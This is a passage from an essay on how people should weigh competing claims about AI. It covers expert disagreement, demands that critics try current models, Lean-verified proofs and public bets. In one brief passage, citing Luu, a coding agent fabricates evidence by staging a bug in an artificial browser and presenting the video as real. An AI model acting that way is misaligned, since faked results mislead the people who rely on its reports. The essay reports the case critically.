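Counting experts works only if they have judged for themselves. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. They would agree with him whether or not he was right, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. A hundred employees of one AI company who discuss the same forecasts with each other are far less slavish, but they don't provide a hundred independent judgments either. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that novices often shouldn't rely on how many experts hold a view, but argues that Goldman's reason isn't true in general. For example,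 a follower's agreement can be evidence if she is good at choosing whom to follow.

Using Goldman's list well can also take expertise. A novice may not know which experts are independent, or which of their past predictions were hard. Track records are easiest to check when the prediction was plain. For example, anyone with a chatbot could test LeCun's prediction about pushing a table.

### Judging outside one's own field

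In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne writes about people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another, where they are not. His examples include the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted vitamin C for health benefits that medical experts denied. Ballantyne concludes that we should doubt whether such people are reliable outside their own fields.

People usually accuse outside critics of AI of judging matters they haven't studied, but the charge applies just as well to AI researchers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. He knew a great deal about image recognition, but his advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals adopt new tools and who answers for a missed tumour, and he had no special knowledge of those matters.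 Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of images and was wrong about the timing.

AI researchers can also step outside their expertise when they make claims about minds. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2022 that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Knowing how to train a network doesn't give someone a theory of consciousness. But it is less clear here which field has the relevant expertise, because philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about consciousness too. Collins would add sociology to the fields that AI researchers neglect, since he thinks human intelligence belongs more to societies than to individual brains.

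Economists trespass in the other direction, as Acemoglu did with his claim about the limits of learning from humans.

The economist Noah Smith objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, where he asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The objection is serious for AI because if AI researchers could decide that the future of work belongs to their field, labour economists would become the trespassers. A reader quoted in *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* suggests a useful limit, that the charge applies to answering questions outside one's field but not necessarily to asking them. For example, a historian who asks an AI company how it checked its training data for test questions is not trespassing.

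Many forecasts require expertise in several fields. "AI will do half of all office work by 2030" combines claims about capability, adoption and wages, and hardly anyone is an expert on all three. The conditional forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected help because they let economists answer an economic question without judging whether the assumed AI would arrive.

### Professional rules

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, tells members in its code of ethics (last revised in 2018) to work only in areas where they are competent and to say so if they find they lack expertise the work requires. It also asks them to be honest about their qualifications and to give thorough, objective evaluations of computer systems, including their risks.

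Taken seriously, the ACM's code would restrain a computing professional who makes confident public predictions about employment as much as one who evaluates a model without understanding it. It doesn't apply to philosophers or journalists. Under the code, members should also share technical knowledge with the public and respectfully correct misleading statements, so experts have a duty to explain. Papert's remark about Aunt Agatha probably would not have met that standard.

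STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has gone further for its 2027 meeting. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers feared a flood of submissions and talks by speakers who can't answer basic questions. They now publish every submission under its authors' names and allow each author at most five submissions. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

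Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the main ideas of the proof and why the result matters. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Reviewers could therefore reject a correct proof because nobody who submitted it can explain it. The rule makes sense because STOC is a place for researchers to meet and learn from one another, as well as a way to collect true results.

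It's too early to say whether the rules work, because decisions aren't due until February 1, 2027. The limit of five papers hasn't prevented submissions from about doubling. The two previous meetings drew about 800 each, and STOC's public list now has 1,665, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers thought reasonable to expect. Authors may also use AI to prepare their slides, so a determined author could memorise a talk.

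The paper repository arXiv requires authors to take responsibility for their papers instead of requiring them to understand the methods. Maruccia (2026) reports that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of its contents, however the authors produced them. Authors who leave in clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes, face a one-year ban. This rule is easier to enforce than STOC's because a moderator can see a leftover chatbot remark but not whether an author understands a proof.

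STOC's rule applies the norm of learning the technical methods first to people who present results, whereas most people who invoke that norm apply it to critics. Someone can have a correct proof without understanding it, just as a critic can be right about a waiting list without knowing anything about attention mechanisms.

### Why experts still disagree

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. All three know the technical methods, so a lack of that knowledge doesn't explain their disagreement.

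Collins and Evans note that studies of scientific controversies repeatedly find fully qualified experts disagreeing. Outsiders normally see a science after its experts have settled most of their arguments, so they expect unity. The public has been watching AI from the start, and outsiders lose confidence when they see a dispute at this earlier stage.

Technical knowledge leaves many questions about AI open. Experts can explain how a model computes its next token, but they can't yet predict how well the next model will do at tasks nobody has tested. The arguments about extinction that Koçak and colleagues studied conflicted mostly over causes and forecasts. Experts who agree on the mathematics can also give different weight to benchmarks and to results from real work, as Lifland and Erdil do. Some of the premises concern how governments will react or what risks are acceptable, and even Turing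 Award winners have no special authority on those questions.

Technical knowledge probably helps somewhat. AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public on Todd's scorecard. But people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to work on it, and anyone with high expectations would have scored well in a period of rapid progress.

Disagreement among experts weakens a common use of the norm, which is to tell a critic that she would change her mind if she learned the methods. Someone who shares LeCun's reasons for doubting that superintelligence is near may be wrong, but learning how attention works is unlikely to show her why, since LeCun already understands it. She can't cite him, however, to defend claims that no informed skeptic would make, such as that a chatbot looks up its answers in a stored copy of the internet.

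## Whether critics must first try current systems

Knowing how attention works doesn't tell anyone what the newest model can do. Many enthusiasts say that a critic has to use the model to find that out. Their argument runs like this:

1. People use the word "AI" for systems that differ greatly in ability and change every few months.
2. Most people form their opinion of AI from the systems they have used themselves.
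3. So people who have used only weak or old systems will underestimate the current ones.
4. So critics should try the current systems before they judge them.

The first three steps are mostly right. The last step is stricter than necessary, because a critic can also learn from a good record of what somebody else did with a system. Some criticisms don't depend on what the newest system can do.

### Karpathy's two groups

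In April 2026 Karpathy wrote that two groups of people were talking past each other. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, his post said that one group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and judged AI by its silly mistakes. The other used the newest models inside coding agents for professional work in programming, mathematics and research.

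Karpathy gave two causes for the gap. One was the age and price of the version people had used. The other was that the latest gains had come mostly in technical fields, where answers are easy to check. Companies also put more effort into those fields because business customers pay well for them.

ChatGPT's voice mode is a good example of the first cause. Willison (2026) pointed out that people expect an AI they can talk to to be the smartest one, but voice mode was still running on a GPT-4o-era model. When he asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024, two years earlier. On July 8 OpenAI replaced the model with one that passes harder questions to GPT-5.5, and Willison found it very impressive. Someone who tried voice mode in June and someone who tried it in August could therefore disagree completely about ChatGPT, and each be right about the version they used.

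Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February, according to KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). Free users of ChatGPT could send its default model ten messages every five hours before they had to use a weaker one, and a $20 subscription raised the limit to 1,280 a day.

Karpathy's second cause limits what enthusiasts can ask of critics. If the gains are mostly in programming, a novelist who pays for the best model may see little improvement in her own work. Trying a coding agent would teach her something about AI, but it wouldn't show that she was wrong about how much AI helps with novels.

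### Ptacek and Ludicity

Programmers had already been arguing about this for a year. In June 2025 Thomas Ptacek, of the hosting company Fly.io, published *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. He wrote that people who had tried and failed to program with a language model six months earlier weren't working as serious users now did, because they had copied code out of a chatbot instead of running agents. An agent tests the code, so if the model calls a function that doesn't exist, the agent gets an error and corrects it. Ptacek therefore considered made-up answers more or less a solved problem in programming.

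Ptacek's claims were more modest than his title. He was writing only about software, and was inclined to believe the skeptics about art, music and writing. He edited almost everything a model wrote for him, and no model had access to his company's live systems. He also imagined a programmer who gives agents 13 jobs, accepts five of the results, sends five back with comments and throws three away.

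His argument about errors covers only those that a compiler or a test can catch. An agent can also write code that produces no errors but does the wrong thing. In *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career* (2026), a programmer who now leaves nearly all his coding to AI writes that the remaining problems are mainly of this kind, and that when the code doesn't do what he needs, the AI probably didn't understand what he needed.

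A software consultant who blogs as Ludicity replied to Ptacek in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*. He accepted that skepticism could have been right six months earlier and wrong now, but asked why enthusiasts had sounded exactly the same back then. He wanted somebody to demonstrate the new methods instead of dismissing everyone's past experience. He had watched videos of people programming with AI, and thought it looked useful for some tedious problems but not vastly faster than his own work. Ptacek had quoted a friend who felt he was "sipping rocket fuel" and had no reason to lie. Ludicity answered that people can be wrong about their own productivity without lying.

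Ludicity's question is a good one, because if people praise a tool in the same words whether or not it works, their praise is no evidence that it works. But the question applies to skeptics too. Bjarnason (2026) says in *Have I hardened against LLMs?* that his views on the technology are roughly the same as when he published the first edition of his book on it, and that he still thinks it useful only for a narrow set of purposes. If a critic's estimate of usefulness stays the same while the systems change a great deal, readers can't learn much about the current systems from that estimate.

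### What changed in 2026

Some enthusiasts later conceded part of Ludicity's point. In February 2026 Willison quoted Karpathy as saying, with some qualifications, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Four months earlier, Karpathy had called the agents of the day "extremely impressive". Both remarks may be sincere, since an agent can impress an expert and still fail too often to be reliable. If Karpathy is right about December, it was reasonable for programmers to find agents disappointing in June 2025.

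Other programmers dated the change to that winter. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's software site, puts it in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In *AI tribalism*, Lawson (2026) says he changed his mind after AI reached some threshold, though he couldn't tell whether the model, its training or the agent's design was responsible. The AI still made dumb mistakes, but a second AI tool found them, including some he would never have thought of, and he had the agent fix them.

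In *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), James Bennett calls the usual answer to studies with disappointing results, that the participants used older models, self-discrediting. If enthusiasts announce a revolution with every new model, he argues, all their earlier announcements must have been wrong, so there is no reason to believe the latest one.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a technology can make several large advances in a row. Even someone who has raised four false alarms can be right the fifth time. Bennett has a good reason not to take an enthusiast's word for it, but there is now evidence of a large change that doesn't depend on enthusiasts' impressions, such as the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index.

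Bennett's main argument doesn't depend on which model people use, so a critic can make it without having tried a coding agent, and telling him to try one doesn't answer it. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he holds that faster coding speeds up only part of the job. He takes the point from *No Silver Bullet*, a 1986 essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who suggested elsewhere that five sixths of the time on a software task goes to things other than coding. If so, instant coding would make the whole task only 1.2 times as fast. Bennett also cites a 2026 report from CircleCI, a company whose service tests code changes automatically. CircleCI found that most teams saw little or no increase in their overall output, and that only 70.8% of attempts to merge changes into the main version of a program succeeded. That was the lowest rate in over five years, and CircleCI recommends 90%.

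Later events have weakened another of Bennett's examples. The internet company Cloudflare had used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, and other AI agents had reviewed the code. The first public release couldn't run even the basic default application and reportedly had many security problems. In August Willison quoted the programmer Paul Dix on a similar job in which AI translated a program from one programming language to another. The AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months, and the result now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix accepts that having the original program for comparison made the job easier, but says that AI can produce very complex software if people build a good way to check it. This is the kind of demonstration Ludicity asked for, though one success doesn't show how often such projects fail.

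### "You used the wrong version"

Advice to try something newer becomes unfair when it never ends. In *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now* (2025), the programmer Glyph lists the answers he kept hearing. When he got a bad result from a free model, he was told he should have paid for one. If he had used ChatGPT, he should have used Claude, and if he had used a chatbot, he should have used an agent. He asked, "What configuration, exactly, would let me make a categorical claim about these things?"

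His question reveals two different claims. "AI can do this" may mean that some combination of model, tools and prompt will succeed. Failures can't refute that, since there is always another combination to try, but a single success can prove it, so the person who makes the claim should produce one. Failures can refute the second claim, "This model, with these tools, does most tasks of this kind." Someone who responds to those failures by recommending a different model has replaced the claim with a new one.

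Blaming the user's skill works in much the same way. Ptacek wrote "skills issue" about programmers who can't cope with reading the repetitive code that a model produces, and he may be right about them. But if success takes skill, the claim should be that skilled people can get good results, with an estimate of how long the skill takes to learn. Bennett adds that enthusiasts can't consistently say both that programming with AI takes long practice, so that people who wait will fall behind, and that it lets anyone write software. Both claims might be true of different programs, such as a household budget and a bank's payment system, but then enthusiasts have to say which kind they mean.

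Users who complain are sometimes right. In March and April 2026 many people reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting too long for answers.
- On March 26 a bug began to delete the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Claude then seemed forgetful and repeated itself.
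- On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. One of its tests later showed a 3% drop in performance because of this.

Anthropic had undone all three by April 20. The models were not at fault, as Willison noted, and people who used them through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. Two programmers could have used Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, one through Claude Code and one through the interface, and disagreed about how good it was because they were running different software. Anthropic's own tests and staff didn't reproduce the problems at first, so anyone who blamed the users' prompting would have been wrong, even though the developer's results appeared to support them. This was the second such case in eight months. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had traced similar complaints to three other bugs.

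### What each side should supply

An enthusiast can make a claim testable by giving five details. The case of Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, shows why one of them is needed. In February 2026 he wrote a viral essay about an AI that built and tested whole apps for him. Eadicicco (2026), in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, reports that experts doubted the story partly because he was vague about the model and the app. He later told her that he mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, on a "medium to high complexity app".

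| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version and product | Until July 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older model than its best text mode |
| Settings | Claude Code's default amount of reasoning changed while the model's name stayed the same |
| Task | Shumer's description could fit almost any app |
| Number of attempts | Ptacek's imagined programmer accepts five results out of 13 at the first try, but could show off only those five |
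| A record that others can reproduce | Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults |

A skeptic who reports a failure should give the same details. "AI can't plan a wedding" is much less informative than "In May the free version of ChatGPT booked the band for the wrong day in three tries out of four." A skeptic who says what AI can't do now should also have evidence about a current system and make a reasonable effort to get it to work, since failures under poor elicitation show little about what the system can do. Saying beforehand what would count as success also helps.

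A skeptic can examine evidence about current systems without using them. In 2025 a Cloudflare engineer used an AI agent to build a library for handling logins. He had expected to laugh at the results but was shocked that the code looked pretty good, and he invited people to read the project's history. Glyph read it and thought that the project might still be mostly a blend of existing code, but he admitted that it counted as evidence. He also found that he would hate to work this way even if it were free, efficient and harmless, which is a judgment about the work and doesn't contradict the engineer. Glyph acknowledged having "woefully little experience" with the tools and concluded that he couldn't prove his case against them, which few people on either side admit about their own case.

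A failure of the free version is still good evidence about the free version. Millions of people use it, and companies offer it under the same name as the better one. A teacher doesn't need to test a $200 subscription before warning parents that the chatbot their children use gets history wrong.

### Mollick's request and Bender's refusal

On a podcast, in a passage that Bender quotes, Ethan Mollick asked critics to take "the maximalist approach of trying to make AI do stuff" and to test the hardest possible case instead of walking away. He compared this to a stringent test in science. The comparison fits claims that a system can't do something, because failures are much stronger evidence after determined attempts.

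Bender answered, "No, thank you." She doesn't think it is her job to set up test cases that companies can use to "prove" their systems are useful, or to do their product testing for them. She sees her job as using her knowledge of linguistics to help people make better decisions about the technology.

Bender's other reasons concern the effects of using AI at all. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, she describes someone who used an image generator to make pictures of characters for a role-playing game. Bender mentioned the artists whose work companies had taken without permission, the workers who have to look at horrific material so that users don't see it, and the energy the systems consume. The player was persuaded only by her point that every use helps to justify training the next system and building the next data centre.

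Bender's refusal is reasonable for claims of this kind, because they don't depend on how good the finished system is. Trying the system also might not change a critic's mind. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* is by a programmer who has used chatbots and agents a good deal and still has deep non-technical worries about them. Bender can also fairly say that a company should pay to test the products it sells, and that a school needn't buy a product until somebody has shown that it works.

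But Bender also makes claims about what the systems can do, and her refusal leaves a gap in the evidence for those claims. She told the radio station KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". Answering listeners' questions on her podcast with Hanna, she said that companies will always announce a better version but that "fundamentally it's all the same on the inside" (Hanna and Bender, 2025). In her view, when a chatbot doesn't say something stupid, it is by chance.

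These claims need evidence about particular versions, because two models can have the same basic design and very different error rates. If a new version answered 98 of 100 unfamiliar questions correctly and an older one answered 60, "by chance" would be a poor explanation of the difference. Bender could use results from researchers she trusts instead of running such a test herself. She would then give the companies no free labour and still learn whether the new version was better.

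### What personal use can't show

Even a critic who does everything Mollick asks will learn only part of what matters. Romero (2026) argues in *Why Smart People Can't Agree on Whether AI Is a Revolution* that both enthusiasts and skeptics are mostly telling the truth about their own lives. He imagines a friend who lends you a magic wand. You try it on your work and get a mediocre document, and the friend says you did it wrong and should buy a better one for $20 a month. It would be normal to conclude that the wand is a toy.

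Romero thinks a person's job, temperament, experience with software, city and sense of identity all affect what AI does for them. For example, a lawyer who drafts briefs with AI and corrects them with twenty years of judgment may gain a lot from it, while another who tests it on the subtlest question in her field will find it overrated. Romero is persuasive about honesty, and his argument is a good reason to ask people what they used AI for before calling them gullible or lazy. But he goes too far in saying that people's experience of AI is not determined by AI. The Claude Code users who struggled in March had the same jobs and temperaments as in February, but the software had changed. Trying AI can also do more than confirm what people already believe, as the Cloudflare engineer found.

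Experience is also a poor guide to rare errors. If a system makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing none in 50 tasks is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If a thousand people each gave it 50 tasks, it would make about 500 serious mistakes, yet around 600 of those people could truthfully report none. A user would need about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one serious mistake, and would still have to notice it.

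Users may not notice an agent's mistakes. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes an agent that produced a convincing video of a bug appearing after a certain change to a program. He was suspicious, so he repeated the steps by hand and found that the agent had staged it in an artificial browser. He still became a heavy user of agents. Other mistakes take time to appear. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport reports hearing from a senior engineer who had been enthusiastic about Claude Code and later wrote that features he had made with it had crashed his company's product. When users say that they verify everything, Bender asks, "How do you know?" The question is fair, and answering it requires the kind of testing she declines to do.

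Personal use is just as weak as evidence about average effects. Bjarnason, in *Trusting your own judgement on 'AI' is a huge risk* (2025), calls self-experiments gossip and compares them to taking a homeopathic remedy for a cold and crediting it with a recovery that would have happened anyway. This is a good objection to anyone who says that AI makes them faster, because they can't see how long the same work would have taken without it. METR's first trial found that experienced developers could be wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

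The objection is much weaker against the claim that AI wrote a working program, because a program doesn't get written on its own the way a cold goes away on its own. The Cloudflare project therefore shows that an agent supervised by an engineer could produce a working login library. It doesn't show that the library was secure or that the engineer saved time, and Bjarnason is right that one person working without a comparison can't establish either.

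Users also tend to miss the effects on other people. Bennett quotes the head of the software company Tailscale on a programmer who gets code from Claude in three minutes instead of 30. If he passes it on unread, he saves 27 minutes, but the colleague who reviews it still needs five hours and now has to deal with code nobody has checked. In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, an experienced programmer says agents have helped him deliver some of the best code of his career, but he has also had to untangle broken code that junior developers accepted from theirs. Those juniors may well have thought the agents were working fine.

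## Ways to settle a claim that do not depend on who makes it

When programmers disagree about whether a piece of code crashes, a third person can run it and find out without comparing their experience or honesty. Few claims about AI are that easy to check. Three methods can still make the judgment depend less on who makes the claim: machine-checked proof, commitments that people make before they know the result, and structured collaboration between opponents.

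| Method | How it works | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A small program verifies every logical step | Whether a statement follows from stated assumptions | Whether it is the right statement, and what the proof is worth |
| Commitment in advance | People fix a question, a deadline and a way of judging, and often stake money | Who was right about that question | Why they were right, and whether they will be right again |
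| Structured collaboration | Opponents work out what they agree on and what evidence would change their minds | Where exactly they disagree | Usually, who is right |

### What a proof checker checks

Human referees can fail to settle whether a long proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales decided that only a computer could settle the question, so in January 2003 he announced a project to write out the proof in a form a computer could check. He finished in August 2014.

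Lean is now the usual tool for this work. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) dates it to 2013. Lean has a large layer that translates what a person or an AI has written, with all its shortcuts, into a minimal logical language, and a small layer, the kernel, that checks the translation step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's books balance without knowing the business.

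The kernel can be small because the checks it performs are simple. In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When an author applies that function to a proof of A, the kernel only has to confirm that A is the statement the function expects a proof of. Checking a proof of 17 million lines takes an enormous number of checks, but each is about as simple as this one, and none requires understanding what the proof is about.

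Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two answers to the objection that using one computer program to check another's work is circular, especially since Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written Lean's proof-checking kernel several times in different languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. Lean's checker also follows fixed rules literally, whereas a language model works with probabilities.

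People still have to confirm two things. One is that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ, which turns one complex number into another, and the places where it equals zero. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. In ordinary notation it is:

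For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Each condition in the statement matters. The function is zero at −2, −4 and so on, so the statement would be false without an exception for those points. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to return something everywhere, so the statement excludes that point too. The most dangerous mistake would be to add a condition that no number can meet. The statement would then be trivially true because it applied to no numbers, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof.

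A reader also needs to check that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, a statement to accept without proof. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. The kernel would accept this proof, since the conclusion does follow from the axiom. The trick is easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

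### How people checked the Riemann proof

On November 12, 2026, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? These questions are a good test of this proof because Buzzard wrote them before anyone outside knew of it.

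Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing one-line definition, which he did not write. Dozens of people compiled the code. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, documented his checks on a public page, as described in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and a separate build on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file. A tool called comparator confirmed that the code proved the intended statement, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

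The checker could still have had a bug, but every kernel that people tried accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, took only 28 minutes on 80 parallel threads, according to Xataka. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked from an inert export of the code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere with them. The Lean and Mathlib communities gave these details in a statement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes at length.

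Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero". The result also no longer depends on the original 17 million lines. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 300,000 lines meant to be readable and another of about 76,000. The next day Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced that his checks of the shorter version had found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

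An extension of the proof has been checked less completely. On November 29 the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider class of functions. An outside check found that the new code compiles but assumes three further theorems as axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* points out that somebody still has to compare these with the published theorems they are supposed to represent. The kernel can't do this, because the published versions are in English.

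### The claim of a flaw

The claim of a flaw that spread on the day of the announcement came from someone who presented herself as a physics graduate student. Three days later she wrote that people had deciphered the code and that it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. This kind of objection is serious because a kernel can't detect that a proof proves the wrong statement. But Buzzard's first and third questions also covered it, and by then the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified both the statement and the proof.

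Singal attributes the claim's spread mainly to demand from skeptics who expect the whole AI business to collapse, and Marcus helped amplify the claim. Timing probably mattered too, because for about a day nobody could point to a finished check. Her academic standing may have reassured some readers, but the university told Singal that she had left its physics doctoral programme in 2017. A stranger with no degree could still have found a real flaw, and anyone with Lean could have confirmed it.

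Alpöge himself made another false claim about the proof. In his announcement he said that his attempt at a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and The Algorithmic Bridge and many others repeated the figure. On November 23 he apologised and said the figure had been a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Nobody had been able to check the page count because he hadn't released the pages, so people took his word for it.

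### A proof without an explanation

Most mathematicians who complained about the proof did not say it was wrong. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and said Alpöge should first have prepared an exposition that people could follow. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer it at all.

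Alpöge concedes much of this. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and later that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He said he hadn't wanted to attach a sloppy written account to this problem and didn't think he could write a readable one.

Alessandro Masullo, a former doctoral student of Conrad's, had been working alone on a different proof for almost 12 years, without AI. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Masullo released his unfinished draft on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, though he said it was not ready to circulate, and Conrad called it credible and without major gaps. Conrad may well have felt for his student when he objected, but Granville and Radziwiłł made similar complaints, and the complaint is reasonable whoever makes it. A mathematician who learns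 only that the hypothesis is true has learned little, because almost everyone already believed it. Mathematicians hoped a proof would give them new ideas to use elsewhere.

Terence Tao and James Maynard, both Fields medallists, were more favourable. Tao said that the proof would take time to digest but that there was at least a human author to consult. Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" of it on the first day, though he added that one has to be careful that a Lean verification proves what one wants it to prove. He told *Nature* that the proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people properly understand it. His Oxford colleague Jonathan Keating was already shocked in October, when OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. He called the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most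 important problem in mathematics*.

An explanation is emerging much faster than Granville's complaint might suggest. Alpöge had already written in the note that the argument builds on a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which solves a simpler related problem. Rubinstein has set out the main argument in 15 steps. It constructs objects that must be divisible by very high powers, and shows that this conflicts with a limit on their size. For instance, a number divisible by 2^100 can't be smaller than 2^100 unless it is zero. His fuller account runs to 265 pages and still lacks several intermediate results. Two other versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI.

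Whether Alpöge should have waited is a question about professional conduct that no one can settle with a proof checker. He left a great deal of work to other people, but they could begin at once, knowing that they would not find a gap in the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute gives its million-dollar prize only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

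The check also doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to Claude, let alone whether the result amounts to superintelligence. Few disputes about AI can be stated in Lean. Software is the main exception outside mathematics, and Lean began as a tool for verifying it. A Lean proof could show that Ana's rota program never assigns a nurse to two wards at once. But if she forgot to include the rule about rest between night shifts, the proof would still be valid and the program could still schedule nurses without enough rest.

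### What a bet reveals

People can commit to claims about the future before anyone can prove them. A bet sets the question and the deadline, and gives both sides a financial reason to be precise.

A bet puts a bound on what the bettors believe. Suppose someone stakes 10 against 1 that a claim is true. If p is the probability of the claim, the expected gain is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10, which is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. In general, a person who risks S to win W should think the probability of the claim is above S/(S + W). The person who takes the other side reveals much less, because they only need to think the claim has a better than 1 in 11 chance of being false.

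These bounds assume that people care only about the money. Someone may take a bad bet for the publicity, or refuse a good one because gambling seems vulgar. The sums in bets on AI are usually small enough for such motives to matter.

The Riemann proof has already settled one bet. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that there would be a proof by the end of 2026. Schwartz won with about six weeks to spare, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Litt could easily have hedged at those odds. Other forecasts from shortly before the announcement were far off. Thirty-five days before it, Tao suggested "maybe 2050". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting 2035. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, as Understanding AI reports.

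Schwartz deserves credit for a prediction that most people would have thought absurd. But as Mowshowitz describes the terms, the bet was on a proof by any means, so Schwartz would have won even if Masullo had finished first and AI had contributed nothing. A single win is also hard to interpret, because bettors who lose on equally bold predictions attract less attention.

#### Caplan and Barnett

The economist Bryan Caplan has won nearly all his public bets. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams, he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI could get A's on at least five of six of his midterms by January 30, 2029. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, and when Caplan gave it the same exam, it got an A. Caplan said he was stunned and now expected to lose.

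The deadline is still two years away, and GPT-4 has earned only one of the five As the bet requires. But the bet has already been more useful than most arguments, because Caplan wrote down in advance what would count as success. That made it hard for him to call the exam a poor test once GPT-4 passed it, and he didn't try to. The bet does have weaknesses. Caplan marks the exams himself, and although he was scrupulous about it, a less honest bettor could mark harder. Old exams may also turn up in training data. And doing an economist's job takes much more than answering Caplan's exam questions, which is all an A shows a model can do.

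#### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, published a more ambitious bet in December 2024. It concerns whether AI will be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text.
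3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description, or by talking with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human involvement.
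8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same terms.
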